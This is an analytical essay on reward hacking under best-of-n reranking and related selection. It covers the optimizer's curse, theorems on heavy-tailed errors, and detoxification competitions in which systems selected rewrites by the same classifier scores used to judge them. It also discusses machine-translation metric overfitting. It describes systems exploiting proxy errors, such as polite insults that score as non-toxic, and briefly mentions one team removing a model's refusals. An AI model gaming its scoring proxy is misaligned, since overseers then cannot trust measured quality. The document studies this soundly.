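The regressional kind is the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, because Bayesian shrinking corrects for it. Its example is choosing basketball players by height alone, which selects tall players who are on average worse than their height suggests. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they involve a sudden change in behaviour outside the familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their design allows, an error that can't be predicted from readings on ordinary days.

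Selection alone can produce both regressional and extremal errors, so both can occur in a reranker with a fixed generator. A polite insult can be a regressional error if the classifier happens to score that wording's toxicity too low, or an extremal error if the classifier relies on rude words and so misses the whole class of insults without them. With more candidates, either kind of polite insult is more likely to be selected, but only extremal error is likely to make average quality fall, because average quality keeps rising when the only error is normally distributed noise.

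Causal failures require an intervention, such as editing the candidates or training the generator on the score. If clean texts in the classifier's training data happen to be short, a generator trained on the classifier's score may produce shorter sentences, which score better. A reranker using the same classifier only favours the short sentences already in the pool. Manheim and Garrabrant would class that as a worse regressional or extremal error.

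When the generator is fixed, adversarial failures can come from a user who writes the source with the filter in mind. They would arise within the system only if the generator adapted to the score. Gao and colleagues use the term "adversarial" only for a model that actively manipulates its score, and they considered their 2022 models too weak to do that.

### When more selection lowers quality

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define reward hacking for systems that select among finished outputs. Their definition covers any method with a setting, such as n, where increasing the setting raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold above which average true quality is always lower than it was at the threshold, while the average proxy score keeps rising. In the example with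 exploits, the threshold is nine candidates. The normal model has no such threshold, so it shows the optimizer's curse without reward hacking.

Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier, broader definition. They call a proxy hackable if one possible system has a higher average proxy score but a lower average true quality than another. The product score is hackable in this sense as soon as one polite insult outscores one good rewrite, because one system could always write the insult and the other the rewrite. Khalaf and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether true quality actually falls while the proxy score rises as one particular method selects harder.

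Their analysis again uses percentiles. If q(u) is the average true quality of candidates at score percentile u, the average quality of the best of n is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that f has at most one turning point, so quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Reward hacking is the third pattern, and it occurs if quality improves with the score at the bottom of the ranking and worsens with it at the top. The paper describes hacking as inevitable, but quality ends by rising in two of the four patterns, so whether hacking occurs depends on what the highest-scoring candidates are like.

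Quality can also rise and fall several times along the ranking, so there may be more than one turning point as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that the top 1 percent of candidates by score are acceptable, the next 9 percent are exploits, the next 40 percent are acceptable and the bottom half are bad. A single random candidate is acceptable 41 percent of the time. That rises to 63 percent for the highest-scoring of three candidates, falls to 29 percent for the highest-scoring of 25, and rises again to 84 percent for the highest-scoring of 180. The claim of a single turning point holds if quality has a single peak along the ranking. This may often be roughly true, but a developer can't assume it without rating some candidates.

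To choose the selection strength, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and trusted quality ratings, converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the n at which the slope of f is zero:

∫₀¹ q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In one illustrative example, a candidate's quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is its score percentile written as a fraction. Quality peaks just above the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. If the best possible candidate has a quality of 1, a random candidate averages 0.19. Picking the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 candidates gives the highest average quality, 0.68, while picking the highest-scoring of 180 gives 0.17, slightly worse than choosing at random.

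The algorithm can also tune two gentler methods. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λS), where S is the proxy score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates at random for each input and keeps the one with the highest score. When the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

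Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods in two settings. In the first, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the relation between proxy and quality among the top-scoring summaries. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent higher quality than plain best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates. In the second, they used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and trained small reward models to imitate the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for true quality. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and tuning n or λ avoided the fall. Where the proxy conflicted with quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

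Both tests need measurements of true quality at least once, for tuning. For a detoxifier this means human ratings, and collecting them on random candidates is inefficient. The best of 180 candidates lies on average at the 99.4th percentile, and only about three of 500 random candidates would rank above that. Most of the ratings would therefore have to come from high-scoring candidates. HedgeTune also finds one setting for all inputs, although exploits may be common for some and absent for others.

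### Heavy-tailed errors and a score that stops at 1

Researchers have also studied what happens to the winning candidate when selection becomes extremely strong. The result depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. Financial returns are a standard example.

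Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two contrasting results for S = Q + E when quality and error are independent. Both concern the average quality of outputs that score above a cut-off t, as t rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

E[Q | S ≥ t] → E[Q]

so the selected outputs end up no better than random ones. A very high score is then most likely due to one enormous error, which says nothing about quality. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe an even worse case. If both follow power laws and the error's tail is thicker, quality and score are negatively correlated among the top scores.

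Kwa and colleagues also examined real reward models, which score chatbot responses. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were close to normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. If light-tailed errors are also independent of quality, quality should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues had already seen it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved score also make the output bad. The polite insult is an example.

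Independence is the weakest assumption in these theorems, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a formal version of Goodhart's law without it. Kwa and colleagues themselves show that a natural substitute fails. In their counterexample, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for candidates of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The highest scores then go to middling candidates with lucky errors, so quality stops improving however strict the cut-off. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, but either way quality stops growing.)

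The product score lies between 0 and 1 once negative similarities count as 0. If true quality uses the same scale, no error can exceed 1, so the heavy-tailed theorem doesn't apply. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, but their remark concerns training, in which one huge reward can outweigh many ordinary ones. A reranker uses only the order of the scores, so mapping any unbounded score into the range from 0 to 1 with an increasing function wouldn't change which candidates best-of-n selects.

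The limit therefore offers a reranker little protection. An exploit with a quality of 0 and a score of 0.90 beats a good rewrite with a score of 0.80, and a larger error would do no more harm because the reranker would choose the same sentence. The light-tailed theorem doesn't apply either, because its conclusion is that quality keeps growing without limit, and a rewrite can't be better than perfectly inoffensive and faithful. When a score is bounded, very strong selection yields the quality of the highest-scoring candidates that the generator can write. We can learn what those candidates are like by reading them, but not from the theorems about tails.

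### The decline in experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these as proxies for choosing among a generator's responses, and looked up how the large model scored the winners. With d as the square root of the KL, the results for best-of-n fitted

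quality = d × (α − β d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first term is the gain from selection and the second is the loss from exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Quality peaks at d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the formula, the loss eventually overtakes the gain because the gain grows with d and the loss with d². Going from five candidates to 180 multiplies d by 2.3 but d² by 5.2. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies with more training data also did better. A larger generator benefited less from selection, but its quality peaked at nearly the same KL. Because normal, independent noise can't make quality fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failures, in which selection reaches text unlike the proxy's training data.

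Their measure of true quality was itself a model, similar in design to the proxies. In a later paper, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested the decline against correct answers. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer each question up to 512 times and used a reward model to choose an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 candidates. On a harder set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. They reduced the decline by lowering the scores of unusual candidates. Translation researchers have also measured what happens when a learned metric chooses among many outputs.

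The decline isn't universal. Wang and colleagues saw little of it in their best-of-n test, though their judge was not fully independent. Later theory allows for both outcomes. Gao and colleagues described a curve that fitted their proxies, while Khalaf and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to the quality of the top-ranked outputs, which can vary by scorer and task. None of these experiments used STA × SIM, so they can't show whether a detoxifier's quality peaks as candidates are added, or at what number.

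### Can a reranker do harm if the generator is sound?

Reranking never changes the generator, so it can only return text that the generator would sometimes have written anyway. This gives some protection against rare exploits. An output that the generator writes with probability p wins with probability at most n × p, since it must first appear among the n candidates. If an exploit turns up once in a million candidates, a pool of 180 selects it for at most 0.018 percent of sources.

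The limit rules out the strangest exploits. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for sequences of word fragments that would get a high score from a reward model. They found one that the Llama model would produce with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so it will never appear among a reranker's candidates. A generator trained by reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because training can make an extremely rare output common. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model in KL divergence than best-of-n did, though it reached a slightly higher peak in quality.

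Choosing from more candidates can make a generator's occasional errors much more frequent in the final output. A generator that writes a polite insult once in a hundred attempts may be good enough to use on its own. But if a score prefers the insult and chooses from 180 candidates, the final output is a polite insult for 84 percent of sources. The exploits a reranker selects are also ones the generator writes fairly often, so they tend to be fluent, ordinary sentences that a hurried reader could easily approve.

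The protection weakens further when the winners become training data. If a new generator learned to reproduce the winners from pools of fifteen exactly, its exploit rate would be 14 percent instead of 1 percent. Reranking fifteen of its candidates would then select an exploit 90 percent of the time, as often as choosing from 225 of the original generator's candidates, because each of the fifteen would be equivalent to the winner of an earlier pool of fifteen. Real training copies the winners less exactly, but SmurfCat does combine training on winners with reranking. With exact copying and pools of five in both rounds, an exploit rate of 1 percent would become 22 percent.

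## What happened when systems were selected and judged by the same scores

A reranker that keeps the candidate with the highest STA × SIM raises the average STA × SIM over a test set whether or not the text improves, because the winner for each source sentence scores at least as high as a randomly picked candidate would on average. If the developers then evaluate the system with the same two models, part of the gain they measure was certain before they ran the test. This is called circular evaluation, and the evaluations of SmurfCat, MetaDetox, Tatoxa and SynthDetoxM were all circular to some extent. Three of the four systems were also judged by people or by a language model that took no part in the selection.

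### SmurfCat and the crowd ratings of 2024

In the 2024 competition, Dementieva and colleagues ranked the entries by J on 600 toxic sentences in each of nine languages. They had already released the toxicity classifier that supplies the STA. SmurfCat reranked its candidates with that classifier and LaBSE, the same two models the leaderboard used, and came first with an average J of 0.523. The second-place entry, lmeribal, has the same score in every language as Rykov and colleagues report for SmurfCat before its last round of training, so Rykov's team probably held the top two places.

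The organisers then had crowd workers rate the output of 17 teams on 100 sentences per language. The workers judged whether the source or the rewrite was more offensive, whether the two had similar meanings, and how well formed each sentence was. A rewrite got full marks for fluency if it was no worse than its source. The human joint score multiplies the three results. The organisers describe this as the same formula as J, but they calculated their published figures by multiplying each language's averages, the method that Krishna and colleagues had criticised. An unchanged copy would score about 0.5, because a worker who finds neither text more offensive gives the rewrite half marks.

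| System | Place on J | J | Place with raters | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmurfCat | 1 | 0.523 | 2 | 0.741 |
| nikita.sushko | 3 | 0.465 | 4 | 0.712 |
| VitalyProtasov | 4 | 0.445 | 3 | 0.723 |
| erehulka | 5 | 0.435 | 5 | 0.708 |
| SomethingAwful | 6 | 0.431 | 1 | 0.774 |

The raters put SomethingAwful first. Its team prompted Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, after altering the model's weights so that it would not refuse toxic input. The team used a different model only for Amharic, a smaller one that it had trained itself.

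The organisers give no correlation between the two rankings, but it can be calculated from their tables. Across the 15 entrants with ratings in all nine languages, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. J therefore separated good systems from bad ones quite well, but was much worse at ordering the good ones. The five systems in the table are the top five of the 15 on both measures, and among them the correlation is −0.10. Five systems are too few to conclude much from, but developers who tune a system to a leaderboard are usually competing near the top.

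The agreement also comes more from similarity than from non-toxicity. Across the 15 systems, the automatic averages correlate with the raters' averages at 0.79 for similarity but only 0.41 for non-toxicity. The classifier ranked SmurfCat first for non-toxicity, while the raters ranked it eighth. The raters' averages are close together, between 0.82 and 0.92, so small differences can move a system several places, but there is little sign here that the raters noticed a difference matching SmurfCat's large lead on the classifier's score.

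If selection inflates a system's J, raters should score the system lower than its J suggests. A straight line fitted to the other 14 systems predicts a human score of 0.81 at SmurfCat's J, but raters gave SmurfCat 0.74. This shortfall is in the expected direction, but it is only about as large as the prediction's standard error. Other systems that did not select by these scores missed the line by similar amounts.

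### Where SmurfCat's lead came from

J has a third factor that SmurfCat did not select for. In 2024 this was ChrF, which counts the character sequences that an output shares with a human rewrite. A system can therefore raise its J score by writing like the competition's annotators, and SmurfCat had trained on thousands of human-written pairs. This could explain a gap between J and the raters even if STA and SIM had no errors. The organisers' tables by language can be used to check this.

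| Average over nine languages | SmurfCat, automatic | SomethingAwful, automatic | SmurfCat, raters | SomethingAwful, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | 0.856 | 0.753 | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Similarity | 0.877 | 0.848 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| ChrF, or rated fluency | 0.655 | 0.639 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Joint score | 0.523 | 0.431 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

On a log scale, about two thirds of SmurfCat's automatic lead over SomethingAwful comes from the classifier and only about an eighth from ChrF, so similarity to the human rewrites explains little of the difference between these two systems. In English, it explains more of the difference between SmurfCat and Team cake, the raters' favourite, which prompted the chatbot Kimi. The raters gave Team cake 0.907 and SmurfCat 0.832, but on J Team cake scored 0.408 and SmurfCat 0.602. Roughly two thirds of the gap in J comes from ChrF. Team cake reworded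 more freely, but the raters still found its meaning similar to the source in 94 percent of cases.

The two scores that SmurfCat selected by differ most clearly from the raters' judgments in German. SmurfCat scored higher than SomethingAwful on both the classifier's STA (0.921 against 0.799) and LaBSE similarity (0.923 against 0.904). The raters rated SmurfCat lower on both non-toxicity (0.856 against 0.898) and similar meaning (0.83 against 0.99). SmurfCat had the highest J in German but came ninth of the 15 with the raters. But in Ukrainian, SmurfCat was first on J and with the raters, by a wide margin. Both scores were higher for SmurfCat than for SomethingAwful there, and the raters agreed.

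In Hindi, SmurfCat's J of 0.355 was higher than the human rewrites' 0.298, even though the human rewrites get a perfect ChrF because the test compares them with themselves. Raters gave the human rewrites 0.965 and SmurfCat 0.683. The classifier caused the reversal by giving the human rewrites an average STA of only 0.367, although raters judged them at 0.975. In Chinese, its average for human rewrites was even lower, at 0.266. A reranker that uses this classifier in Hindi or Chinese will often reject a clean candidate in favour of one that the classifier happens to score higher. But VitalyProtasov's system also beat the human rewrites on J in Hindi, and the organisers describe no reranking in it. Raters gave its Hindi output 0.873, much higher than SmurfCat's. A system could therefore get a high J in Hindi without selection and still produce good output.

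SmurfCat and SomethingAwful differed in more than selection. SmurfCat's generator has 3.7 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the 70 billion in SomethingAwful's Llama model, and larger models usually write better. With 100 sentences per language, the sampling error in the difference between two average human scores is roughly 0.02, so a gap of 0.033 could be partly luck. SmurfCat beat SomethingAwful on J in all nine languages, while the raters preferred SomethingAwful in five and SmurfCat in three, with a tie in Amharic.

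Rykov and colleagues never published a run of SmurfCat without reranking. The closest comparison is between the model before and after preference training on the reranker's choices for the test sentences. This training raised average J from 0.515 to 0.523, with a small gain in every language. No human rewrites leaked into the training, but it adapted the model to the test sentences and towards the scores used to evaluate it. Only the later version has human ratings, so the gain of 0.008 could reflect better writing, better adaptation to the classifier, or both.

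Dementieva and colleagues suspected that some teams had tuned their models to the public leaderboard's metrics, with "potential overfitting" as a result, but they named no team. They had released the classifier for participants to use, and Rykov and colleagues described their reranking openly, so there is no evidence that SmurfCat broke a rule.

### Ranking systems and ranking sentences

A score can rank systems well and still be nearly useless for choosing between two rewrites. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* tested automatic measures on individual rewrites by correlating each measure with the 2024 human ratings, which cover 16,600 pairs of a source text and a system's rewrite. ChrF, which J uses as a proxy for fluency, had a near-zero correlation with rated fluency in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. The paper attributes this to paraphrases, which share few characters with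 the human rewrite even when they are fluent.

Newer measures from machine translation, which use a trained model to compare the source, the output and the human rewrite, correlated positively with the fluency ratings, weakly in German and Hindi and moderately in Amharic and Russian. Correlations with these ratings are limited partly because the ratings hardly vary. In a training set that the organisers later built mostly from ratings of this kind, 92 percent of the rewrites had full marks for fluency, and no measure can correlate strongly with ratings that are nearly all the same. This doesn't fully explain ChrF's weaker result, however, since the newer measures did better on the same ratings.

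Averaging explains how J can rank systems much as raters do even though one of its factors is a poor measure of a single output. Suppose one system's rewrites are better than another's by 0.05 on average, and a score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each rewrite. Over 600 sentences the errors mostly cancel, and the better system gets the higher average score more than 99 percent of the time. But a reranker using the same score to choose between two candidates that differ by 0.05 picks the better one only about 55 percent of the time. A leaderboard correlation of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence that a score is fit for reranking.

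Errors in the scores cancel out only if the scores are as likely to be too high as too low. When a system selects its outputs by score, the optimizer's curse makes the scores of those outputs too high on average. Testing on more sentences makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this bias. A leaderboard can therefore overrate a system that selects by its scores, even if it compares the 14 other systems, which ignore them, fairly.

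### Training directly on the classifier

The MarSanAI team trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, using the competition's toxicity classifier for the reward. Raters gave its English output 0.889, third among the entrants and level with the human rewrites at 0.885, though one might expect this entry to show the worst reward hacking. They found the meaning similar in 98 percent of cases, more than for any other system in English. In Russian the team scored 0.704, seventh among the entrants. Its average on the official table is only 0.177 because the seven languages it did not enter count as zero.

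Nothing went visibly wrong, which may be because the training didn't push the classifier's score very high. MarSanAI's English output had an average STA of 0.788, well below SmurfCat's 0.934 and even the 0.864 of the human rewrites. A model that has moved only a little towards a reward has had little chance to exploit it. MarSanAI therefore shows that training on this classifier can be compatible with good output, but not what would happen with longer training. The rating also rests on 100 English sentences, too few to separate 0.889 from 0.907 or 0.864.

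### MetaDetox and the 2025 judge

The 2025 competition had no new human ratings of the entries. Dementieva and colleagues changed how they calculated J and added a second leaderboard with a language model as the judge. MetaDetox came second on J in the nine languages with training data, scoring 0.6850 against the winner's 0.6852. Bourbour Hosseinbeigi and colleagues had used the competition's scores at several stages of the system. They reranked candidates, chose among three styles by the official J, and tried five sets of example rewrites in the prompt for each language, keeping the set that scored best. J varied by up to 0.05 either way at the stage where they compared these sets.

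The MetaDetox team tested reranking on 100 English sentences and reports a J of 0.681 without it and 0.742 with it. They attribute the difference mainly to lower toxicity and better fluency. This is the only published comparison with and without reranking for any of the four systems, but the team also used J to choose the system's output. The paper doesn't specify which candidate the system returned without reranking, or whether it still used J to choose among styles. MetaDetox's official score on the full English test is also 0.742. Either the score on the 100 sentences happened to match the full-test score to three decimals, or the team compared a score on 100 sentences without reranking to the full-test score with it.

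J can rise by 0.061 without any improvement in quality. Suppose the J scores of a sentence's three styles differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The highest of three such scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping it raises J by about 0.06. The actual differences between styles surely aren't all due to chance, but we can't tell from J alone how much of them is.

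Under the 2025 formula, copying every toxic sentence unchanged earned an average J of 0.475 in the nine languages, compared with 0.126 in the 2024 competition. The human rewrites earned 0.854 in 2025, so MetaDetox's 0.685 is a little over halfway between the score for copying and the score for human rewrites. In English, copying earned 0.353 and the human rewrites earned 0.822. The reported gain from reranking is about an eighth of that difference.

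MetaDetox scored below unchanged copies of the input in two languages. Its J was 0.415 in Amharic, where copying scored 0.461, and 0.498 in Tatar, where copying scored 0.510. Since the team kept the version with the highest J for each sentence, adding the original insult as a fourth version would have raised its Amharic average to at least 0.461, even though returning an insult unchanged does not detoxify it. The language-model judge did not score copies higher, and gave MetaDetox 0.626 in Amharic against 0.380 for copying.

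That judge's ranking is the best evidence that MetaDetox's high place was not just an effect of selecting by J. The organisers had trained the judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on human ratings of earlier detoxification systems, and it used neither LaBSE nor the toxicity classifier. In the nine languages with training data, MetaDetox ranked first among the systems with 0.812, ahead of the J winner at 0.798 and just behind the human rewrites at 0.822. MetaDetox rose on this leaderboard, whereas it should have dropped if it had earned its J mainly by exploiting the scores.

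In the six new languages, MetaDetox ranked third on J but fifth with the judge, which scored it 0.691. This could reflect overfitting to J, but the judge is also less reliable in these languages because its training ratings came only from the original nine. In Hebrew, the judge scored the human rewrites at 0.528, below 10 of the 14 teams in the table. Fluency was hard to score in every language. The organisers tested several models, found correlations with human ratings below 0.35, and concluded that none was suitable.

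MetaDetox's place also depends on DeepSeek, the large model behind it, and on a detailed prompt, so it can't be credited to reranking alone. Another team, d1n910, prompted a DeepSeek model to reason step by step, and the organisers mention no selection among its outputs. Under the judge, d1n910 scored 0.742 in the nine languages, 0.070 less than MetaDetox, and 0.674 in the six new ones, only 0.017 less. The prompts and possibly the models differed, so these gaps are at best a rough estimate of what reranking added.

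Selecting among several outputs did not guarantee a high ranking. The team ylmmcl generated rewrites with three models and chose among them by evaluation metrics, but came eleventh of the 14 teams on J and thirteenth with the judge. An entry called SomethingAwful, which shared its name with the raters' favourite of the year before, chose the best of five outputs by how much they overlapped in wording, and came last on both leaderboards. The quality of the candidates and of the score evidently matters more than whether a system selects among outputs.

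### Tatoxa's 180 candidates

Tatoxa chooses from 180 candidates, so it would be the most interesting case for anyone who expects more candidates to do more harm. Alimova and colleagues report that it had a J of 0.695 on the competition's Tatar sentences. The next best system, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to further edit a trained model's output, had 0.640. On another 701 sentences that they collected themselves, Tatoxa had 0.680 and the best rival, Claude Opus 4.6, had 0.660.

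All these figures come from the J score. Alimova and colleagues collected no human ratings of the outputs and ran no test without reranking. The separate factors are consistent with selection by STA and SIM. On the competition's sentences, Tatoxa has the highest STA of the 11 automatic systems, at 0.982. Its similarity of 0.859 ranks sixth, which is good for a system that removes so much toxicity. It ranks seventh on fluency, which it did not select for. Deleting words on a toxic word list gave higher similarity (0.896) and fluency (0.825) than Tatoxa, so Tatoxa's whole lead over that method comes from the classifier score.

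The classifier does little better than chance in Tatar, and Tatoxa appears to use the same model to choose among the 180 candidates and to score the winner. If so, an STA of 0.982 means that the classifier nearly always rated at least one of the 180 candidates non-toxic. Some of the gain is probably real, because Tatoxa was also trained on 31,218 translated pairs, while the other versions of its base model in the comparison had far less exposure to Tatar, or none. A native speaker could settle much of this by comparing 100 winners with 100 candidates picked at random from the same pools.

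### When selected outputs become training data

For SynthDetoxM, Moskovskiy and colleagues kept the rewrite with the highest product of scores for each toxic sentence, which gave them 4,000 pairs per language, and trained mT0-XL on those pairs. Training raises the probability of every target sentence given its source, whether the target was selected because it was a good rewrite or because the scores were wrong.

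Training averages away the random errors of the selection and keeps the systematic ones. If the classifier overrates one odd misspelling in one sentence, it appears once in the training data and the model will hardly learn from it. If the classifier overrates a whole kind of rewrite, such as insults in polite words, the pattern appears in many pairs and the model learns it as part of the task. If 1 percent of all rewrites are insults of this kind and the selection always picks them over other rewrites, choosing among five puts nearly 200 of them into each language's 4,000 pairs. The trained model can then produce such insults at its first attempt, without a reranker.

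Testing the trained model with STA and SIM can't reveal the problem, because both scores were already used to select these outputs. Moskovskiy and colleagues tested their model with these scores and compared it with one trained on 400 human-written pairs per language.

| Language | STA × SIM, human pairs | STA × SIM, 400 selected pairs | STA × SIM, all selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.612 | 0.597 | 0.655 |
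| Russian | 0.637 | 0.729 | 0.778 |
| Spanish | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.744 |

The selected data did better in Russian and Spanish even at equal size. In German it did better only with ten times as many pairs, although the paper describes it as better in every setup. One would expect these gains from examples chosen for a high product of the scores, however well or badly the examples read.

Moskovskiy and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had no part in choosing the pairs, compare outputs from both models side by side. It rated the model trained on all the selected pairs better in 59 percent of cases and the one trained on human pairs better in 19 percent, with 22 percent ties. When the two training sets were the same size, the model trained on selected pairs was still rated better in 58 percent of cases, so the larger amount of data isn't the main reason. This is good evidence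 that selecting pairs by the product of the scores did not fill the training data with bad pairs.

Training the model on the human pairs after the selected ones lowered STA × SIM in all three languages. GPT-4o's judgments again agreed with the product, favouring the version without this extra step by 47 percent to 21. With the extra step, J rose in Russian, from 0.521 to 0.540, but fell in Spanish.

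GPT-4o may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier, and language models sometimes favour text written by other language models, as all of SynthDetoxM's rewrites were. More importantly, the comparison was between selected machine rewrites and human rewrites. Measuring the effect of selection would require training a second model on rewrites picked at random from the same five sets. It is quite possible that modern language models write good training examples and that choosing among those examples by the product adds little, or even does slight harm.

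### How much gaming the results could reveal

Severe reward hacking would have been visible in these results. If SmurfCat's reranker had replaced most good rewrites with refusals, unrelated remarks or near-copies, raters would not have placed it second of 15. The judge ranked MetaDetox first, and GPT-4o preferred SynthDetoxM, which is also evidence against a collapse in quality. These systems used pools or groups of five candidates, so a collapse was unlikely unless exploits were common among the candidates.

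Reranking could easily have made SmurfCat's output moderately worse without anyone noticing. SmurfCat came second, but raters saw only the rewrites it returned, so the reranker may have helped or hurt. To find out, a team would have to show raters the selected candidate and a random one from the same pool, without saying which is which. If reranking lowered the share of acceptable rewrites from 80 to 75 percent, a simple comparison of two separate samples would need about 1,100 sentences in each to detect the drop reliably. The 2024 competition collected ratings on 900 sentences per system, and none of those ratings were of rejected candidates.

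Like the classifier, the ratings can miss polite insults. Raters who compare a polite insult with a profane source may give it full marks, and the 2025 judge was trained on the same kind of comparison. So if SmurfCat's or MetaDetox's reranker did favour polite insults, the STA would not have shown it, and the independent ratings would have counted most of those insults as successes too.

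## What machine translation shows about selecting by a learned metric

Machine translation tests selection by learned scores more cleanly than the detoxification competitions do. A translation system can easily generate a hundred or more versions of a sentence, and researchers have trained several metrics to predict how people would rate each version. Researchers can therefore select a version with one metric, score it with the others, and have professional translators check all the metrics.

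### Two ways to select a translation

The simpler method is best-of-n, which generates n candidates and keeps the one that a quality estimator scores highest. A quality estimator is a metric that needs only the source and the candidate. Detoxifiers select candidates in the same way, using the product of STA and SIM as the score.

Many translation metrics also need a human translation to compare with, which doesn't exist for a new sentence. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gets around this by using other outputs of the same system as stand-ins, called pseudo-references. It keeps the candidate that is most similar to them on average:

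choose the y in C(x) that maximises (1/|S|) Σ u(x, y, r), summed over every r in S

Here x is the source, C(x) is the set of candidates, S is the set of pseudo-references, |S| is their number and u is the metric. The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. If the pseudo-references reflect the model's probabilities, the candidate with the highest average similarity to them has the lowest expected loss. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) uses the same 100 samples as both candidates and pseudo-references.

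Suppose a German sentence means that a bridge opened in 1932, and the system writes three candidates. The similarities below are invented and leave out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to every total.

| Candidate | With A | With B | With C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The bridge opened in 1932." | – | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B: "The bridge was inaugurated in 1932." | 0.80 | – | 0.84 | 0.82 |
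| C: "The bridge was opened in 1937." | 0.90 | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |

Candidate C has the highest average, although its date is wrong and the other two agree on the right one. It wins because its wording lies between theirs and this metric hardly responds to the date. If the metric deducted 0.20 for a mismatched year, the averages would be 0.75 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.67 for C, and A would win. The method finds a consensus only on features that affect the metric.

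### When one metric selects and others judge

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 candidate translations per sentence from Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language pairs. They compared the selected translations with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next fragment.

Selecting translations with the metric MetricX cut the average MetricX error score by more than half, from 1.58 to 0.656. The selected translations also scored better than the greedy ones on two other learned metrics, XCOMET and CometKiwi, but slightly worse on COMET22 and BLEURT. A researcher could therefore report either an improvement or a small decline for the same translations, depending on the metric.

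Kovacs and colleagues also collected human ratings. Compared with these ratings, learned metrics overrated translations selected with the same metric, as one would expect from circular evaluation. They also overrated translations selected with other learned metrics. The second finding is more troubling because the usual precaution against circular evaluation is to judge with a different model. Metrics trained on similar ratings, or built on similar language models, can overrate the same bad translations.

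Selecting by a learned metric can still improve translations, though the metrics' scores make the improvement look larger than it is. In an earlier human evaluation that Amrhein and Sennrich cite, people preferred translations selected with BLEURT to beam search output if the translation model was good enough.

Kovacs and colleagues then selected with several metrics at once. People rated the results higher than translations selected by a single metric, which is much better evidence of improvement than a rise in any automatic score. One simple way to combine metrics with different scales is to rank the candidates by each metric and average the ranks. A bad translation that one metric overrates then has to rank well on the others too to be selected. But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its metrics share, and the human ratings suggest that learned metrics share quite a few.

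### Measuring overfitting with the other metrics

*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much more the selecting metric gains than the others do. A small translation model generated 256 German candidates for each of 2,037 English sentences, and the researchers used each of five metrics in turn to select among them. To put the metrics on a common scale, they converted each metric's results to standard deviations from its average across the selection methods. They then averaged the results of every metric except the one used for selection. They use "overfitting" to mean that the selecting metric rises while the others rise much less or fall.

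The table shows the results of choosing translations by COMET score, using all 256 pseudo-references. The last column, calculated from the published scores, divides each metric's gain by the gain from always picking the candidate that scores best on that metric.

| Metric | Without selection | Selected by COMET | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 75.1 | 83.1 | 75% |
| CometKiwi | 74.1 | 78.9 | 56% |
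| BLEURT | 53.8 | 57.1 | 24% |
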